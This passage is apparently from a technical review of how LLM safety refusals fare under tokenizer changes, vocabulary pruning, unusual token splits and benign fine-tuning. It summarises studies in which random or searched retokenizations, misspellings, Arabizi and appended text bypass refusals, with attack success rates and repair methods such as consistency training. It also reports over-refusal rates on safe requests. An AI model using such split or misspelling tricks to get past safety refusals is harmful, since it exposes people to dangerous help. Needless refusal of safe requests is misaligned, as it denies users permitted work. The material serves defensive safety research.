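The function f measures how far apart two probabilities are. (The full version also raises each probability to a power, which is left out here.) Suppose the original model writes "cannot" as "can" and "not", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the new tokenizer has a single token for the word. The teacher's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the student's is 0.3, and f is the usual Kullback–Leibler term, the loss for this stretch is

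0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ 0.023,

and it reaches zero when the student also gives 0.4. The second term covers everything else that the model might have written. A full comparison would need the probability of every possible stretch of text, and there are infinitely many.

In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026), Singh, Wu and colleagues compare the models byte by byte instead. They convert the teacher's token probabilities into next-byte probabilities and give the student an extra output layer that predicts up to ten bytes at a time. They train the student to match the teacher's byte probabilities, then remove the extra layer. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) also uses the original model to guide training, but relies on its internal behaviour and needs only a few GPU hours.

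In principle, distillation is better suited to preserving refusals than plain next-token training, because it trains the student to match the original model's outputs, including its refusals. But this matching happens only on the training text, so if that text contains no harmful requests, nothing in the loss directly protects the refusals. Both of these distillation studies trained on the Tülu 3 instruction data, and instruction datasets often include refusals, so a refusal test on the resulting models might reflect fresh safety training as well as the transfer.

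### What survives in chat models

Both distillation studies moved the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B to the Qwen 2 tokenizer and tested it on MMLU and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. The table shows their results as percentages. "Fine-tuning" means training on the instruction data without a teacher. MinED is an older distillation method that pairs each token with the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary.

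| Study | Method | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Original model | 66.3 | 60.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 26.7 | 57.1 |
| | Byte-level distillation | 30.6 | 58.3 |
| | Likelihood matching with fine-tuning | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| | MinED | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* | Original model | 76.6 | 62.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 65.6 | 60.7 |
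| | MinED | 71.0 | 60.9 |
| | Likelihood matching with fine-tuning | 74.1 | 61.8 |
| | Likelihood matching alone | 76.3 | 61.6 |

In the 2026 comparison, three distillation methods kept the MMLU score within about two points of the original, but the IFEval score ranged from 30.6 to 62.8, a difference that MMLU alone would not have revealed. Singh and colleagues conclude that their byte-level objective doesn't preserve the structured output that instruction following requires. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning without that objective did even worse.

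The two studies also report very different IFEval scores for fine-tuning the same model with the same tokenizer and dataset: 26.7 in one and 65.6 in the other. Scoring may explain part of this 39-point gap, since IFEval has stricter and looser scoring rules and even the unmodified model's scores are ten points apart. The gap is too large for scoring alone to explain, so training details probably matter as much as the choice of method. Results also depend on the model. Likelihood matching alone kept almost all of Llama's IFEval score, but on Gemma 2 2B the score fell from 62.5 to 53.2, lower than with any other method tested.

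Chat training hardly changed the embeddings of Mistral-7B. Minixhofer and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 98.6% between the embeddings of Mistral-7B-Instruct and those of its base version. When they gave the chat model the base model's embeddings, its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation marked from 1 to 10 by GPT-3.5, went from 7.33 to 7.48. This suggests that the chat model's behaviour is stored almost entirely in its other weights. If refusals are stored there too, which the experiment did not test, they could survive a change of embeddings as long as the new vectors are good enough.

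The quality of the new vectors makes a large difference. With the GPT-2 tokenizer and no further training, the same chat model scored 6.56 using vectors from the hypernetwork and 5.03 using vectors from FOCUS, an older method that builds each new vector as a weighted average of the vectors of shared tokens. *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) addresses the small remaining mismatch between base and chat embeddings. It uses the tokens that both vocabularies share to estimate a linear map from base to chat embeddings, then applies the map to new vectors learned on the base model.

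*Bolmo* (2025) describes a similar separation between body and embeddings in a model that reads bytes. The researchers converted the base version of Olmo 3 7B to bytes, then subtracted the base model's layer weights from those of the instruction-trained Olmo 3 and added the difference to the converted model. Its IFEval score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, against 66.9% for the instruction-trained original. This method works only if the instruction-trained layers still function with the base model's embeddings. The researchers found that they generally do, especially in larger models, but not always.

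Most of these models are small and date from 2023 to 2025. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more drastic change to a larger, more recent model. The researchers cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping only the 256 single bytes, the special tokens and some spare entries. They then trained all of the weights for 179 hours on eight H200 GPUs. About half of the training text came from Wikipedia. The original model wrote the replies in the rest, because in pilot runs training on the model's own current output did not reduce accuracy, while training on data written by others reduced it by 5 to 14 points.

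With the model's step-by-step reasoning ("thinking") off, the strictest IFEval score fell from 81.9% to 76.2%. With thinking on, it rose from 87.8% to 88.2%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 1.3 points in both modes. So with enough training, a modern chat model can keep most of its abilities when almost all of its vocabulary is replaced.

After the first stage of training, the researchers asked the model in English for the Chinese names of 12 technical terms, such as "gradient descent", and it got none right. When they asked about the same terms in Chinese, with the English in parentheses, it got all 12 right. The model still had the concepts but had lost the link from them to the Chinese words, which more training restored. A model midway through a transfer might likewise recognize a harmful request in one language and miss it in another, which is a reason to test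 refusals in every language the model serves.

### Removing tokens

Vocabulary pruning deletes tokens without bringing in a new tokenizer. The savings can be large in small models. Purason and colleagues note that the vocabulary accounts for 170 million of the 270 million parameters in the smallest Gemma 3. But BPE can't produce a long token if one of the pieces it is built from has been deleted, so deleting "inform" could also mean that the token "information" is never used.

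Purason and colleagues avoid this by removing a token only when no other token is built from it. Their algorithm lists the tokens that meet this condition and repeatedly removes the one that is rarest in a sample of the text the model will handle. After each removal, it checks the two pieces that formed the removed token and adds to the list any piece that no remaining token is built from. It never removes single bytes or other basic symbols. For example, it can remove "inform" only after removing "information" and every other token built from "inform".

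The tests covered translation, reading comprehension and common-sense questions in Estonian and English, but not refusals. Pruning is probably the least risky of these changes for a model that keeps serving the same languages. As with adding untrained tokens, a refusal should stay the same if the request splits into the same tokens as before, the refusal's tokens remain in the vocabulary and the model always picks the top-scoring token. This inference doesn't cover requests in a language whose tokens the developer removed. The model still receives such a request, but split into much smaller pieces.

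### The missing refusal tests

None of the transfer and pruning studies above reports refusal rates before and after the change. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which introduces another way to distil between models with different tokenizers, states that its evaluation "does not assess safety or bias" and recommends a separate safety evaluation before deployment. Goddard and Fernandes Neto likewise ask users to evaluate any model for safety after changing its tokenizer.

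Security research also supports running these tests. Altering the embedding layer's output can suppress a model's refusals even when the rest of the model is unchanged. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) shows that a donor vocabulary can carry hidden faults into the model that receives it.

IFEval can't substitute for a refusal test, because its instructions are harmless. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline, and IFEval tests neither step. A model can also do one without the other, as happened with the OLMo 2 models trained on new languages. A model could keep its IFEval score and lose its refusals, since IFEval rewards doing what the user asks.

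An IFEval score can also fall for reasons that have little to do with how well a model follows instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' test without thinking, the number of replies that hit the length limit rose from 5 to 22 out of 541. Those 17 extra replies could account for about 3 of the 5.7 points lost. Byte models tend to get stuck repeating text, which ruins a long answer but might not affect a one-sentence refusal.

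### When nonsense counts as safe

A developer who does run a refusal test after a transfer can mistake a badly damaged model for a safe one, because a model that can't give any useful answer can't give a harmful one either. Goddard and Fernandes Neto's tables include several models this badly damaged. When they put the Llama 3 tokenizer into Mistral NeMo with vectors from FOCUS and no further training, the MMLU score fell to 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 78% to zero. FOCUS normally includes further training, so these scores don't represent the finished method, but they show what a developer would see by testing before that training. Asked how to commit a burglary, a model in that state would probably produce gibberish, which a judge that looks for harmful content would usually pass as safe.

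Less severe damage is harder to spot. Imagine a test with 100 harmful requests:

| | Before transfer | After transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 21 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 9 |
| Incoherent replies | 0 | 70 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 9% |
| Harmful share of coherent replies | 10% | 30% |

After the transfer, the model's coherent replies are three times as likely to be harmful, even though its attack success rate is slightly lower. If the developer then trains the model on more ordinary text to repair its fluency, many of the 70 incoherent replies could become harmful answers.

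Something similar happens in models that read images. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) tested methods that speed up these models by discarding part of the image input, which differs from deleting vocabulary entries. These methods often made the models less safe while they remained useful. When more than 95% of the input was removed, the attack success rate and the usefulness score both dropped by about 40%. Attacks succeeded less often at that point because the model no longer worked properly.

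The refusal rate has the opposite flaw. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword judge counts it as a failure to refuse. The model in the example therefore appears to have lost three-quarters of its refusals. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found by phrase matching that small models refused far fewer unsafe prompts after losing some of their layers, but this doesn't measure how many of the new replies were harmful.

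A test after a tokenizer transfer therefore needs to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately, at a minimum. It also needs to include harmless requests to catch over-refusal. In one experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a model trained only on harmful requests declined 46.5% of ordinary instructions. The unmodified chat model should take the same test, with the same languages, judge and sampling settings.

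## The same request split into different tokens

Retokenization isolates the effect of token boundaries on refusals, because the text, weights and vectors stay the same. Wolf and colleagues used it to test OLMo 2 7B Instruct. With the canonical tokenization, the model gave no unsafe replies to a set of harmful requests. When the researchers split the same requests at random, adding 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe reply. New boundaries alone can therefore remove some refusals, at least when the split is far from the usual one.

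### Models can read unusual splits

Chat models read unusual token splits fairly well, so they can still understand and answer a request altered this way. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the text split at random or into single characters. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
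|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Of the three models, the one in the refusal experiment handles unusual splits worst. Random splits lowered its accuracy on one set of science questions from 77.0% to 39.6%. Finer splits generally did more damage, but some unusual splits helped. Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, instead of from the left.

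This tolerance comes partly from pretraining. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B a passage split in an unusual way, followed by the same passage in its canonical tokenization. The model predicted the second copy almost perfectly, with an average loss of about 0.06 nats per token, compared with about 2.5 for the passage alone. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) As pretraining went on, the model's activations at the end of canonical and retokenized prompts also moved closer together in every layer examined except the last, but never became identical.

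Instruction tuning adds the ability to reply normally to text split into unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that base models given text split into single characters wrote garbled replies full of repeated letters, while models that had been through supervised fine-tuning mostly wrote fluent ones. The fluent replies depended on using the chat template in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model without it, common, correctly spelled words made up 7% of its replies to such text, compared with 79% with the template. Vocabulary expansion often includes continued pretraining without a template, so that training might also weaken a model's tolerance of unusual splits, but this is an inference that neither study tested.

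Most of this evidence is in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models in 27 languages on six tasks covering question answering, mathematics and reasoning. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its usual score, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Languages that the tokenizer already broke into many pieces suffered more. Most of the loss remained when the researchers used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer prompts don't explain it. Although the study didn't measure refusals, its results suggest that a model that tolerates unusual splits in English may not tolerate them in Thai or Basque.

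### How often refusals fail

Wolf and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and kept 200 for testing. They changed only how the request was split, leaving the chat template in its normal form. They also ran an automated search, developed by Geh and colleagues, for splits that make a model more likely to comply. With these searched splits, 40.0% of requests got an unsafe reply when the model always picked its top-scoring token, and 45.8% of replies were unsafe when it sampled. The result for random splits matters more for tokenizer changes, because a developer who changes a tokenizer isn't trying to defeat the model's refusals.

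These rates probably overstate the harm. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 as the judge and checked 56 replies it had marked unsafe. Only 39 were harmful answers; nine were off topic, seven were refusals and one was gibberish. If the same error rate applied to the random splits, the 22.8% would fall to about 16%, but this correction is rough because the checked replies came from an earlier version of the experiment. Rates were also lower throughout with a second judge, but the repairs described below still reduced unsafe replies.

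The earlier version reported an attack success rate of 56.5%, compared with 40.0% after correction. Its chat template omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn when generating replies, and a line break during the search. The researchers both corrected the template and reran the search, so the errors may not account for the whole difference. Still, anyone who tests refusals after changing special tokens should first check that the template is exactly right.

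The damage depends heavily on which token is split. Wolf and colleagues measured how splitting a single token in 20 ordinary sentences changed the probability that the base version of OLMo 2 7B gave to the words that followed. Across 526 possible splits, the median rise in loss was 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. In 39% of cases, the split made the continuation more likely. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence raised the loss by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely. As the researchers split more tokens, up to 20, the loss rose for every sentence, but at very different rates. A tokenizer change that affects few tokens could therefore be harmless for most requests but disruptive for a handful. The experiment measured prediction on harmless sentences, so applying its results to refusals is an inference.

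A developer also cannot easily tell which refusals are fragile. In the earlier version of the attack, the strength of the model's refusal under the canonical tokenization was no better than chance at predicting which requests the search would succeed on.

### What happens inside the model

To find out why the model stops refusing, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the model's activations. For a yes-or-no question, it computes

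p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the activation vector, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. The researchers took h from the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. Both learned from canonical requests only, and the researchers then applied them unchanged to other splits of 63 harmful requests that had played no part in the probes' training.

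| Split of the request | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the searched split | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Searched | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splitting lowered the refusal probe's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the topic probe's by 19. The search lowered the refusal probe's accuracy by another 29 points but did not lower the topic probe's any further. The topic probe stayed well above the 35% accuracy of always guessing the most common topic. So the model can still carry information about a request's topic after losing much of the signal for refusing it.

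The refusal probe has a weakness. It learned from labels for harmful and harmless requests, not from the model's decisions, so it might partly measure whether the model recognizes harm. The researchers chose the last template token because earlier work had found that refusal, rather than harmfulness, is encoded there. They also tested the link directly by adding a refusal direction to the activations:

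h ← h + c · r

Here r is the refusal direction, computed as before. The researchers set the strength c to match the level normally found in harmful requests. They applied the change from the last prompt token onwards, on the 80 requests for which the splits found by the search had drawn an unsafe reply. The model refused 79% of these requests, and the share of unsafe replies fell to 5%. A random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the replies unsafe.

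This is good evidence that the layers that produce a refusal still work, and that the unusual split keeps the signal from reaching them. In the earlier version of the experiment, the same change made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests, so it isn't a practical repair. The probing and steering experiments cover only one model.

### Misspellings and unfamiliar scripts

Zheng and colleagues think that models treat unusually split words as misspelled ones. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to repeat unusually split words and correct any typos, and it got 92% right. But when they asked it which of two words was misspelled, one with a typo and the other spelled correctly but unusually split, it chose correctly only 56% of the time, close to chance.

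If that explanation is right, real misspellings should also weaken refusals. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request and let the tokenizer split the result as usual, the share of unsafe replies rose from zero to 19.5%, nearly as high as with random retokenization. Replacing characters changes the text as well as the tokens, so the two experiments don't isolate the same cause. But the result shows that ordinary typing errors can have a similar effect without any change to the tokenizer, so refusal tests should include them.

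The gap between understanding a harmful request and refusing it can be even wider when the request is in an unfamiliar script. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested harmful requests in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and digits. One model identified the meaning of 78.5% of the requests but refused only 4%, whereas it refused 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. A model that doesn't refuse won't always give a harmful answer, since it may misunderstand the request or reply with a safety warning.

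Among the ten models in that study, the ones that engaged more with harmless Arabizi requests also refused more of the harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96. This fits the suggestion that vocabulary expansion could strengthen refusals in a new language by helping the model process it. But ten models is a small sample, and the models that process Arabizi better may also have had better safety training.

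### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues repaired the refusals with consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way however a request is split. They start with two copies of the chat model, a reference and a student. The reference stays frozen and always receives the canonical tokenization. The student receives the same request in other splits and is trained to behave more like the reference. The method needs no human-written replies or safety labels, because the original model already refuses the harmful requests in their canonical form.

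**Matching the output.** One version compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each next token. The reference first writes a reply y to the canonical request. Then both copies process that reply, each after its own version of the request, and the loss is

D_output = Σⱼ Σᵥ p_ref(v | c, y₍<ⱼ₎) · ln[p_ref(v | c, y₍<ⱼ₎) / p_student(v | s, y₍<ⱼ₎)].

Here c is the canonical request, s is the same request in another split, j runs over the positions in the reply and v over the vocabulary. Suppose that at the first position the reference gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. That position adds

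0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

to the loss, and adds nothing once the student's probabilities match.

**Matching the activations.** Another version compares activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reply exists:

D_internal = average over layers of ‖h_student(s) − h_ref(c)‖² / ‖h_ref(c)‖²

If a layer's reference activation is (3, 4) and the student's is (3, 1), the squared distance is 9 and the squared length of the reference is 25, so that layer contributes 9/25, or 0.36. Dividing by the squared length keeps layers with large activations from dominating. The idea comes from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, in which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore misleading text added to a prompt.

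For each request, the researchers sample eight random splits and calculate the loss for each. They train on the two splits with the largest losses, plus the canonical one, which keeps normal behaviour from drifting:

L = (d_canonical + d_worst + d_second worst) / 3

Training on all nine versions worked about as well but took more computation.

### Why only the request is split differently

The student always learns to write its reply in canonical tokens. Wolf and colleagues prove that splitting the reply at random as well would raise the lowest achievable loss by the entropy of the random splitting, a measure of how unpredictable the splitting is. If a reply has two equally likely splits, the model can't predict which one was used, so its loss on that reply is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however well it predicts the words.

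Splitting the request at random doesn't have this drawback. A good reply depends on the request's text, which is the same in every split, so the lowest possible loss doesn't change. In principle, the model can learn to ignore the split without doing any worse on canonical requests.

The researchers confirmed the difference by training models with StochasTok, an existing method that randomly splits both request and reply. At its highest setting, it lowered the attack success rate to 4.5%, but 42% of the model's output tokens were non-canonical. When only the request was split differently, the share of non-canonical tokens stayed below 0.1%. Non-canonical output usually takes more tokens to write the same text, which makes the model slower.

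### How well the repair works

The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B Instruct. The attack success rate is for splits found by a new search against each model. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a computer process. The last three columns give changes in percentage points from the untrained model's benchmark scores.

| Training | Attack success rate | Refusals on safe XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
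|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| Model's own replies, canonical requests only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| Dataset answers and refusals, random splits | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency of output | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency of activations | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Training on the model's own replies to canonical requests helped little, so the benefit came mainly from the unusual splits. Ordinary fine-tuning on those splits stopped the attack just as well but reduced accuracy more. Its high over-refusal rate may be partly chance, since two further runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%. Differences of a few points between the two consistency methods don't mean much either, because repeated runs of the same method varied by up to seven points.

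Training also restored the refusal signal. Under attack, the original refusal probe's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 92.1% after the model was trained on outputs, and to 98.4% after it was trained on activations. The probe had learned from the model before this training, so the repaired models were using nearly the same internal signal as before.

**Harmful requests are necessary.** About 28% of the requests in the training mix were harmful. When Wolf and colleagues trained on harmless requests alone, with the output loss, the attack success rate fell only to 31.5%, even though this training removed about three-quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for canonical and retokenized harmful requests. The model had learned to process the new splits much more normally, but not to refuse harmful requests split that way. Training on harmful requests alone caused the over-refusal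 mentioned earlier, and the model also declined 61% of the safe XSTest requests. The exact proportion of harmful requests seems less important, since 10%, 29% and 50% all gave attack success rates of 3.5% or lower with the activation loss.

**Shallow splits don't seem to prepare a model for deep ones.** The main experiments used splits that made requests 3.62 times as long on average. When the splits made requests only 1.28 times as long, the output loss left the attack success rate at 16.5%.

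**Extra splits don't make up for having fewer requests.** On Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers kept an eighth of the training requests and replaced the rest with additional splits of those they kept. With the output loss, attack success under sampling rose from 2.2% to 20.6%, and the loss of accuracy on GSM8K grew from 7.5 to 25.9 points. A version that matches activations at the end of the prompt and along the reply had an attack success rate of only 1.3% after the same cut.

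LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute, also helped. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Ghosh and Jyothi had used it with up to 30 copies of each training question, each split differently. This raised Qwen3's accuracy on science questions with random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%, but 30 identical copies raised it to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from repetition. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) also reports better accuracy on random splits and splits found by search after similar training. Neither study measured refusals, so Wolf and colleagues tried the LoRA setup on their own mix of harmful and harmless requests. The attack success rate was 12% or 20% with different splits in each copy, depending on how they chose the splits, and 49% with identical copies.

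### Costs and other attacks

Consistency training also worked against searched splits on two smaller models, but it damaged them more. With the output loss, the attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% on Gemma 3 4B, while their IFEval scores fell by 21.6 and 22.7 points. With the activation loss, Llama lost 29.3 points on MMLU and Gemma lost 54.1 points on GSM8K. Matching activations along the reply as well did less damage, though both models still lost more than 13 points on IFEval. The output loss raised refusals of safe XSTest requests from 6% to 19% on Llama but lowered them from 7% to 4% on Gemma.

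Protection carried over well to misspellings, although the training had included none. On requests with eight replaced characters, OLMo's unsafe rate fell from 19.5% to 1% or less with either loss, but rose to 26.5% after training on harmless requests alone. Protection was uneven against an attack that adds text to the end of a request, as these attack success rates show.

| Model | No training | Consistency of output | Consistency of activations |
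|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |

Training on outputs made two of the three models more vulnerable to this attack. Training on activations appears to have helped all three, but the Gemma result is misleading. The Gemma model trained this way answered 41% of the attacked requests with gibberish, such as one repeated word. The researchers count gibberish as safe because it contains nothing harmful, but the judge had marked much of it unsafe, and the rate of unsafe answers was 64.0% by the judge's count. The Llama model trained on activations answered 24% of harmful requests with gibberish even without an attack, so part of its apparent safety comes from damage to the model.

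Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite, that training on outputs protected models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than training on activations did. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the inputs explain the difference. Two splits of a request contain the same text, so the model doesn't need to represent them differently. A jailbreak adds text, which the model may need to represent even if it should ignore that text when deciding whether to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and attacks.

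### What carries over to a tokenizer change

These experiments apply most directly to removing rarely used tokens without further training. Like retokenization, this splits some words into smaller tokens that the model already has, with their vectors unchanged. The main difference is that pruning changes less of the text. Adding 21 tokens to a 12-token request makes it almost three times as long, whereas Singkul found that removing tokens by usage changed 7.1% of tokens in German text. Wolf and colleagues don't report an unsafe rate for such small changes, so the 22.8% figure shouldn't be used to predict the effect of pruning. A developer can measure that effect by giving the original model the splits that the pruned tokenizer would produce.

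Vocabulary expansion does the opposite, joining several old tokens into a longer one with a new vector. Retokenization can't reproduce this because it uses only existing tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of their main comparison because the Qwen tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving little room for finer splits. Yamaguchi and colleagues added tokens for four of these languages (Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu), where expansion replaces long strings of tiny tokens with fewer, larger ones. A model's ability to assemble words from pieces may not help with a new vector that already stands for a whole word.

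Replacing the tokenizer can split some words into more tokens and others into fewer. Retokenization suggests that refusals could fail even if the new embedding vectors were perfect, but it can't show how much damage imperfect vectors would add.

Continued pretraining makes the new splits familiar, which should make them less disruptive, but the experiment with harmless requests suggests that familiarity is not enough to protect refusals. That model's activations moved most of the way back to normal, and its refusals still failed under attack. Ordinary training can also make attacks more successful. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on answers to harmless Alpaca instructions, using only canonical tokens, the attack success rate for searched splits rose from 40% to 50%. Both results are reasons to test an adapted model, but they can't predict how it will behave because they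 come from searched splits rather than a new tokenizer.

Consistency training might repair refusals after a tokenizer change, with the original model and its old tokenizer as the reference and the adapted model as the student. If the two vocabularies differ, matching the outputs would require a distillation method that works across tokenizers. Matching the activations is simpler, provided the vectors are still the same size and both prompts end with the same template token, which gives the two models a common point of comparison. Wolf and colleagues did not try this, but their results suggest that the training text would have to include harmful requests, which ordinary adaptation data may contain only by accident.

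## How further training on harmless text removes refusals

Developers who add tokens to a model normally train it afterwards, and training can weaken refusals even if the vocabulary stays the same. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. Later studies have measured larger losses and looked for the cause. Most of them train on instructions with answers, whereas vocabulary expansion usually involves plain text, so their figures don't directly apply to it.

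### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They trained all the weights for five passes through the examples in batches of 20, or only 25 updates. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Llama's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%.

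The researchers also gave each model extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, before fine-tuning it on Alpaca. The table shows attack success rates as percentages, averaged over two runs. LoRA trains only small added matrices.

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
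| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

All four models with extra safety training gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on 100 examples they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests. How a model had learned to refuse made little difference. A Llama model that had learned through a form of preference optimization went from 0% to 67% unsafe answers. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another public instruction set, weakened refusals about as much as fine-tuning on Alpaca.

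LoRA protected both ordinary chat models after 100 examples, leaving them slightly safer than before. After 5,000 examples it still protected Qwen fairly well, but Llama's attack success rate reached 44.8%. LoRA therefore seems to delay the loss of refusals more than prevent it. Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. It protected the models less than LoRA did, with attack success rates of 63.3% for Llama and 32.7% for Qwen after 100 examples.

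Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages refusals severely and general ability only mildly, but their headline results for Llama don't clearly support this. After 100 examples, Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its margin over chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely better than guessing. The claim fits Qwen better, since its MMLU score fell by only 4.6 points after 100 examples. The clearest evidence that a model can lose many of its refusals and keep most of its knowledge comes from Llama with LoRA and 5,000 examples, where MMLU fell by just 3.3 points while the attack success rate rose by 38.6 points.

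### Which harmless examples do the damage

One explanation for the loss of refusals is gradient conflict. Each training example moves the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient, and some harmless examples move them in nearly the same direction as harmful ones. If this were the whole explanation, a developer could preserve refusals by leaving those examples out.

Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama. They ranked the Alpaca examples by the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the gradient from a set of harmful examples, then trained on the 100 that conflicted least. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A different ranking method gave 66.7%, but on the model with 10,000 safety examples it did worse than random selection, at 70.6% compared with 63.4%. Conflict therefore affects how much refusals weaken, but they still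 collapse when the model is trained on the examples that conflict least.

The size of the gradient may matter as well as its direction. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that harmless examples with large gradients damaged safety most, while those with moderate gradients taught the new task with little damage to safety. Their method filters out the large-gradient examples during training. This finding is compatible with that of Guo and colleagues, who selected examples by direction.

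The kind of task makes a large difference too. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used three sets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two sets of narrow tasks (school mathematics and medical exam questions). In the main experiment, they trained seven of the models with LoRA on 1,600 examples per run. In all 21 runs on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, with a median rise of 22 points. Training on the narrow tasks mostly left refusals unchanged. For example, when asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave a plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics.

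One exception was OLMo 2 13B, whose refusals weakened by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. Results also varied by chance. Three runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a developer who tests a single run could easily misjudge a training set.

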